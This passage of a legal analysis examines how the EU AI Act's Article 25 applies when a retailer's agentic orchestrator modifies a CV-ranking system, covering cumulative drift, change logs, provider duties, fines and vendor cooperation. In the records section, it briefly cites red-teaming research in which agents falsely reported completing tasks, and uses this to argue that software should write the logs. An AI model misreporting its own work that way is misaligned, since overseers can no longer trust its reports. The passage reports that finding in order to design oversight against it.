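It also makes Article 25(1)(b) hard to apply, because it requires someone to *make* a substantial modification. If the vendor sold the CV-ranking system with an always-on memory, the vendor is probably responsible for the resulting drift. If the retailer turned the memory on against the instructions for use, the retailer has made a change, even if its effects appeared only months later.

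### Many small changes

The orchestrator's weekly revisions could also add up. Suppose the vendor's conformity assessment included a test with 1,000 invented CVs, in which 60% of the suitable applicants seeking part-time work reached the shortlist. The vendor's documents permit revisions as long as this figure falls by no more than three percentage points. Over five weeks, the orchestrator makes five changes:

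| Week | The orchestrator's change | Suitable part-time applicants shortlisted | Fall since the previous version | Fall since the assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (assessed version) | 60% | – | – |
| 1 | Prefer people who can start within two weeks | 58% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | Have a new subagent shorten each CV to half a page | 57% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 3 | Favour people who are free every evening | 55% | 2 points | 5 points |
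| 4 | Give more weight to full-time experience | 53% | 2 points | 7 points |
| 5 | Ignore covering letters | 52% | 1 point | 8 points |

As with annual retraining, each change looks harmless beside the version before it, but the system exceeds the limit in week 3 when compared with the assessed version. (In practice the retailer would have to run each version several times, because a difference of one point could be random.)

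The Act's wording supports comparing the system with the assessed version rather than its most recent one, because Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification by what the provider foresaw in the *initial* conformity assessment. The definition does refer to "a change", in the singular, but if that excluded a series of changes, a company could avoid the rule by dividing any large change into small steps.

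Schnurr proposes periodic reassessment for this problem, but only as a backstop that the AI Office could consider. Each reassessment would just check whether a new conformity assessment is necessary.

The proposal suits software that people update a few times a year. An orchestrator that rewrites instructions every week, or every hour, can exceed the limit long before the next review. With an annual check, the retailer in the example would discover only in week 52 that a revision in week 3 had exceeded the limit, after the system had ranked almost a year's applicants. It would be better to run the vendor's test before each revision takes effect and have the software block any version that exceeds the limit. Nannini and colleagues similarly recommend continuously monitoring the system against the assessed baseline and automatically detecting when it passes a set threshold. Once the test exists,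 running it on 1,000 invented CVs takes little effort, which partly answers Schnurr's concern about extra work for companies.

A periodic review would still be useful for effects that the test does not measure. By week 5, for instance, a recruiter who wants to understand a ranking has to consider four new preferences and a subagent that shortens CVs. This makes human oversight harder, but the table does not show it. The retailer could hold the review after a fixed number of changes rather than on a fixed date.

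Schnurr does not explain who becomes the provider when changes by different parties add up. Suppose the change in week 3 came from the vendor's update, while the retailer's orchestrator made the other four. If only the change that crosses the threshold counts, the vendor has made the substantial modification and remains the provider, although the retailer's changes had most of the effect. If the update had come in week 1 instead, the retailer would have crossed the threshold. It seems fairer to ask whose changes had most of the effect, but the Act contains no such rule.

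### Records of what the orchestrator changed

The retailer needs a history of its orchestrator's changes to find out whether and when it became a provider. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of an agent's tool catalogue, memory and policies at set intervals. This is not quite enough for an orchestrator that creates subagents, because a subagent could appear, rank 340 people and disappear between two saved versions. The software should therefore also record each change when it happens.

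| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction versions | The full text, the time, and whether a person or the orchestrator wrote it | When ranking applicants became a standing instruction, and whose it was |
| Tool grants | The tool, the permitted actions, who or what granted access, and when it ended | When a subagent could first read CVs or contact applicants |
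| Created subagents | The goal that led to each one, its configuration and its lifetime, including deleted ones | Whether a high-risk use existed, and for how long |
| Memory and model versions | A copy that the company can restore | Whether different results come from drift or ordinary variation |
| Test results | The same test for every version, compared with the assessed one | When small changes added up to a large one |
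| Human involvement | The original request, any approvals, and who opened the results | When the retailer knew of the new use and accepted it |

The surrounding software should write these entries, not the agents, because an orchestrator's own summary is weak evidence of what it did. Nannini and colleagues cite red-teaming research by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the system's state showed they had not.

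The records will contain personal data, so the retailer cannot simply keep everything. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish authority expects companies to separate agents' memories by user and activity, set strict retention periods and make it possible to erase a person's data. These expectations may conflict with keeping exact copies for later comparison, since an applicant's details may be in the memory that the retailer wants to restore. The retailer can reduce the problem by running its comparisons on invented CVs and keeping applicants' details out of the instructions and memory wherever possible.

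For the candidate screener, the log might show that the manager typed "fill the vacancies" at 17:58 on Friday, and that the orchestrator then created the subagent, gave it access to the CV database and had a ranking by 18:20. It might also show that on Monday morning the head of personnel opened the list, invited the top ten and left the subagent in place for the next vacancy. The retailer became a provider on Friday evening if the hiring goal and the CVs were enough to make the ranking its own act, or on Monday morning if a person had to adopt the new purpose. Without the Monday entry, the retailer could still claim that nobody knew what the orchestrator had done.

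## What the new provider must do and what the original provider must hand over

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, and the retailer has connected the vendor's CV-ranking system to an open web search that the vendor never assessed, so the system now looks up applicants by name. The retailer has very probably become the system's provider under Article 25(1)(b). As provider, it has to show that the whole system meets the Act's requirements, including the parts that the vendor designed.

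### What the retailer owes as provider

Article 16 lists a provider's duties in twelve points. The broadest is to ensure that the system meets the requirements in Section 2 (Springlex, *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems*). The retailer therefore has to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, write technical documentation, and check that the data, accuracy and design for human oversight are good enough.

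Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* sets out the more procedural duties. The retailer needs a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing and record-keeping. It must put the CV-ranking system through a conformity assessment, draw up an EU declaration of conformity, add the CE marking (the provider's sign that a product meets EU rules) and register the system in an EU database. The last few duties listed in *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high risk AI systems* are to correct the system if necessary, prove its conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, and meet EU accessibility rules, for instance so that a blind recruiter can use the system.

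The retailer is still a deployer as well, because it uses the system under its own authority. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page on the Commission's information site, gives the duties that come with that role. Several of them cover the same subjects as a provider's duties but ask for less:

| Subject | What the retailer owed anyway as deployer | What it owes in addition as provider |
|---|---|---|
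| Instructions | Follow the vendor's instructions for use | Write instructions that cover the web search |
| Human oversight | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system | Design the system so that these people can understand and override it |
| Data | Ensure that the input it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative | Meet the quality criteria for training, validation and test data |
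| Logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Ensure that the system records the necessary events |
| Problems | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using it if it presents a risk | Run a monitoring plan and correct the system |
| Informing people | Tell applicants about the system, and tell staff and their representatives before using it on staff | Nothing further |
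| Proof | Cooperate with the authorities | Documentation, conformity assessment, declaration, CE marking and registration |

Because the retailer is now also the provider, some of its duties as a deployer become circular, such as following its own instructions and reporting problems to itself. It would be sensible to give the two roles to different departments, so that people other than the engineers who write the instructions also check whether recruiters can follow them.

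The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it verifies its own quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the Section 2 requirements, and then checks the design and development process. This is harder for the retailer than for a company that built the system, because the retailer did not carry out most of the design process it has to check. The Blue Guide would let it rely on existing tests for anything the web search has not affected, but it first needs to see the vendor's tests.

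Article 43(4), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, requires a new assessment even if the modified system "continues to be used by the current deployer", so the retailer needs one even though it does not sell the system. The retailer must complete the assessment before putting the modified system into service. If management learns in May that an engineer connected the search in February, the retailer is already three months late.

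The first step is to disconnect the search. The Act does not say whether the vendor then becomes the provider again. It probably should, because the retailer is again using the system that the vendor assessed. But this would not excuse the rankings from February to May, which came from a system that nobody had assessed.

The Digital Omnibus makes some of this work easier for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and "small mid-caps" that have outgrown that category, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The Commission must also publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring.

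### The maximum fines

Becoming a provider does not raise the maximum fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* lists a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of either a provider's duties under Article 16 or a deployer's duties under Article 26. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million in either role.

The retailer has many more duties to breach as a provider than as a deployer. A deployer can largely comply by following the vendor's instructions and watching for problems, but a provider has to make its own judgements about accuracy and fairness, and an authority may disagree with them.

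Small mid-caps now face the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million. National law determines the actual penalties, which may also include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

The Omnibus made a larger difference for the vendor. The European Parliament and Council added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4), on cooperation between companies, to the list of breaches that can lead to a fine of this size. Before that, a vendor that ignored a customer's request for documents faced less legal risk.

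### What the vendor has to hand over

Under Article 25(2), the vendor stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", here the retailer's modified copy, and must cooperate closely with the retailer. Even before July 2026, this meant supplying the necessary information, "reasonably expected" technical access and other assistance, especially for the conformity assessment. Schnurr discussed that earlier wording and asked for guidance on which documents and kinds of access a new provider could expect.

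The amended text in the European Commission's consolidated version partly answers this. Where relevant, the vendor's cooperation must now include:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The retailer can cite the word "sufficient" to argue for the information it needs. A product brochure with one overall accuracy figure would not be enough, because it would not show how the system treats different groups of applicants. The retailer would need the test results for each group, a description of the test data and the vendor's risk assessment.

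Known limitations may be the most valuable item, because a customer cannot easily discover them. Suppose the vendor notices that its system tends to rate applicants higher when it has more text about them. This may matter little when every CV is two pages long, but once the system also reads search results, it could favour anyone with a large online presence.

The vendor might give access through a separate test copy, on which the retailer could run the same 1,000 invented CVs with and without the search. The word "targeted" suggests that the retailer cannot demand the source code or weights if it can answer its questions using a test copy.

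Article 25(5) also protects trade secrets and intellectual property, and the amendment does not specify how far this limits what the vendor must disclose. A dispute over the scoring method seems likely, because the vendor may regard it as the most valuable part of its product, while the retailer needs to understand it well enough to design human oversight. As a compromise, the vendor could let a few people at the retailer read the relevant documents under a confidentiality agreement.

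Article 25(2) also doesn't say whether the vendor can charge for its help or how long it must keep helping. If the vendor discovers a new failure mode two years later, the retailer still needs to know about it. The duty to "closely cooperate" can reasonably be read to cover this, but the retailer would be safer with a contract that says so.

The duty is harder to apply when the retailer has turned a general-purpose assistant into a hiring tool, because the assistant's provider may never have written documentation for a high-risk system. "Making available" suggests handing over what already exists, but "sufficient to assess compliance" suggests that the provider may have to produce more. Writing a full set of documents for every customer with a new high-risk use could be a very large burden. It seems more reasonable to expect the provider to share existing test results, answer specific questions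 and give some help with testing.

### When the original provider has ruled out high-risk use

Article 25(2) does not impose these duties on the assistant's original provider if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be "changed into a high-risk AI system". In July, the European Parliament and Council made explicit that this releases the provider from cooperating as well as from handing over documents.

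The vendor of the CV-ranking system probably cannot use this exception, because its product is already high-risk and so cannot be changed into a high-risk system. The vendor can forbid customers from connecting outside tools, and can perhaps sue a retailer that does so anyway. But if the retailer's search is a substantial modification, the vendor still seems to owe the retailer cooperation under the Act. This cooperation protects applicants because the retailer learns the system's weaknesses, though it may feel unfair to the vendor.

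A retailer that ignores the original provider's ban on high-risk use and has the assistant rank job applicants still becomes a provider, with every duty in Article 16 but no right to help under Article 25(2). It can still send invented CVs through the ordinary interface and measure how the assistant treats different groups, but it cannot learn from these tests how the original provider chose the training data or which weaknesses that provider already knows about. Without this information, the retailer may be unable to complete a proper conformity assessment. If so, it must stop using the assistant for ranking or negotiate a licence that allows it. The original provider could also close the retailer's account for breaking the terms.

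The exception is badly drafted in one respect, because it says that "this paragraph" does not apply, and the paragraph also contains the rule that the original provider loses its role. Read literally, a provider that banned high-risk use would remain a provider of the retailer's system, which is the opposite of what it wanted. This is very unlikely to be the intended meaning, since the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation.

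Schnurr asks what form a restriction should take, where the provider should put it, and whether the provider must support it with technical safeguards. The Act requires only that the provider has "clearly specified" it. A sentence on page 40 of the terms does not seem clear if the product is advertised to personnel departments. Whether a ban also keeps the assistant itself out of the high-risk class is a separate question. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the answer depends on all of the provider's materials.

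### Written agreements with other suppliers

The retailer may also need help from companies other than the vendor. The search tool comes from another supplier, and the language model inside the ranking system may come from a third. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply.

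This duty differs from Article 25(2) in several ways:

| | Article 25(2) | Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The original provider | The new provider and each supplier |
| When it arises | After one of the three triggers | Whenever a high-risk system uses or integrates the supplier's product |
| What it requires | Cooperation, with or without a contract | A written agreement |
| Exception | The original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use | The supplier offers the product to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose model |

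The retailer must also make the agreement, so it too can breach Article 25(4). Click-through standard terms are in writing, but they may not cover the help the retailer needs. A large search company may have little interest in negotiating with one retailer. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms, which would make negotiating easier.

The fine may not apply to every supplier. The new entry in Article 99 covers "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that supplies only an ordinary search tool may be none of these. In that case, an authority could fine the retailer for the missing agreement but perhaps not the supplier that refused to sign it.

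The open-source exemption covers, for example, a free program that extracts text from PDF files, so its volunteer developers don't have to sign an agreement with the retailer. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even freely downloadable ones. The amendment reinforces this by adding "AI model" to the products that need an agreement. Schnurr's account of the earlier text does not include that term.

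This could be awkward for the company that developed the 70-billion-parameter model in the fine-tuning example. Thousands of businesses may have downloaded the model without contacting the company, which can hardly negotiate with each of them. A licence that refers to detailed published documentation might count as a written agreement, but the Act does not settle this.

The exemption also helps only suppliers. Article 2(12) contains a general exemption for open-source systems, but it does not cover high-risk ones (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the retailer could not escape its duties by publishing the modified ranking system under an open licence.

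Schnurr questions how Article 25(2) and Article 25(4) fit together. If the assistant's provider has banned high-risk use, it has no duty to help the retailer under Article 25(2). But the retailer's hiring system still uses the assistant, and Article 25(4) has no exception for bans, so it is unclear whether the provider must still agree to help.

The wording supports the retailer's reading. Article 25(4) has an exception for open-source suppliers but none for bans, and the European Parliament and Council did not add one when they revised Articles 25(2) and 25(4) in July. But this reading would remove most of the value of the exception in Article 25(2), because a customer could ignore the ban and then demand much the same help under Article 25(4).

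A narrower reading of Article 25(4) seems better, one that covers only suppliers that have agreed to the high-risk use or at least tolerated it. If a company has clearly refused to supply its assistant for hiring, a customer's breach of those terms should not oblige it to make an agreement about hiring. But if the company knows that the retailer uses the assistant to rank applicants and still accepts payment, it can much less easily rely on its ban on hiring use. The Commission could settle this in its guidelines on Article 25.

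### Why the vendor may never hear of the change

All of these duties to cooperate depend on the companies knowing about each other's changes. Under Article 26(5), the retailer as deployer must inform the provider about serious incidents, and about risks that arise even when it follows the instructions. The AI Act Service Desk's text of the article does not mention modifications. If the retailer connects a web search and nothing goes visibly wrong, it has nothing to report under this rule. Schnurr likewise finds no direct duty for a company to tell the original provider when it modifies a system.

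The retailer must register its modified system in the EU database, but the vendor would have to think to look there. A retailer that does not realise it is a provider will not register the system.

The vendor may be unable to detect the change itself. A provider that offers its system through an API cannot easily monitor many customers, and Schnurr adds that even one with few customers may know little about how they use the system. The assistant's provider might receive a request with a CV and the words "rate this applicant from one to ten", but the provider cannot tell whether it came from a curious employee or from an orchestrator that ranks every applicant. Reading customers' requests to find out would also mean reading applicants' personal data.

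Until the vendor learns of the modification, it will probably go on acting as the provider. It may send the retailer an update that it has tested only without web search. The retailer may assume that the vendor is still responsible for checking whether the system is fair. It would be unreasonable to fine the vendor for failing to help with a modification it had never heard of, so in practice its duty to cooperate probably starts when the retailer asks.

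Gardhouse and colleagues describe the wider problem as unequal knowledge among the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. Model providers usually have more technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers better understand how and where people use the system. Agents widen this gap because some of their risks depend on their tools and setting, so risk management has to continue after deployment.

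In the retailer's case, the model's developer knows most about the training data, the vendor knows how it tested the ranking, and the retailer knows who applies and what the search finds. If the system starts ranking applicants with foreign names lower, the cause could be a bias in the model, a weakness in the vendor's scoring or a lack of search results in the applicant's language. None of the three companies can easily identify the cause alone.

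Gardhouse and colleagues consider the amended Article 25(2) a partial remedy. It requires the vendor to give the retailer information, but it does not cover the model's developer unless the developer was also the system's original provider. Otherwise, the retailer may have to rely on Article 25(4) or on the Act's separate documentation rules for general-purpose models.

Hardly anything in Article 25 requires the retailer to give the vendor information. The retailer's change may even reduce what the vendor learns. While the vendor was the provider, the retailer had to tell it about every serious incident. Once the retailer becomes the provider, the duty to inform "the provider" no longer clearly covers the vendor, even though other customers may be using copies with the same fault.

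A contract can fill much of this gap. It could require the retailer to notify the vendor before it connects a tool, changes the system's purpose or fine-tunes the model, and to keep reporting faults afterwards. The vendor could also add a warning to its settings page, so that anyone connecting an unassessed tool must acknowledge that the retailer may become the provider. The acknowledgement would inform both companies at once and leave a dated record.

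### Systems already in service

Under Article 111(2), the retailer may be exempt from all of these duties if its ranking system was already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, when the rules for hiring systems start to apply, and its design has not changed significantly since. The exemption covers "operators", so it suspends the retailer's duties as a deployer as well as the vendor's duties as a provider. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

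In a recital to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that the deciding date is when the first unit of the same "type and model" lawfully went on the market or into service. If the vendor sold its first copy in 2026, it can go on selling the same design in 2029 without a conformity assessment, and a retailer that buys it then also benefits. The likely results for the retailer are as follows:

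| What the retailer does | When | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the CV-ranking system first sold in 2026, with no change in its design | From December 2027 | The high-risk rules do not apply |
| Buys another copy of the same design | 2029 | The high-risk rules do not apply |
| Connects an open web search | November 2027 | The modified system is already in service on the deadline, so it is probably exempt until the next significant design change |
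| Connects an open web search | March 2028 | The rules probably apply, and the retailer is probably the provider |
| Has a general-purpose assistant first sold in 2026 rank applicants | March 2028 | The retailer is probably the provider, because the assistant was not a high-risk system before the deadline |

The only difference between the third and fourth rows is four months. Companies therefore have a reason to make risky changes before the deadline, when preparing for the new rules would be a better use of their time.

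The exemption also depends on the system's design, whereas a substantial modification can consist of a new purpose alone. If the retailer starts using an old ranking system for promotions in 2028 without altering it, the change of purpose would normally make the retailer a provider under Article 25(1)(b). But the retailer could argue that the Act still does not apply because the design is the same. An authority might reply that a system's purpose is part of its design. The retailer has the better argument on the text, even though its employees would face a use the vendor never considered.

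A vendor that relied on the exemption may have no conformity assessment. In that case, if the retailer connects a web search in 2028, it cannot consult an original assessment to see whether the vendor foresaw the change, and the vendor may have little technical documentation to hand over. A retailer that expects to alter an older system should first find out what documents exist, because it may have to prepare the system's first conformity assessment itself.
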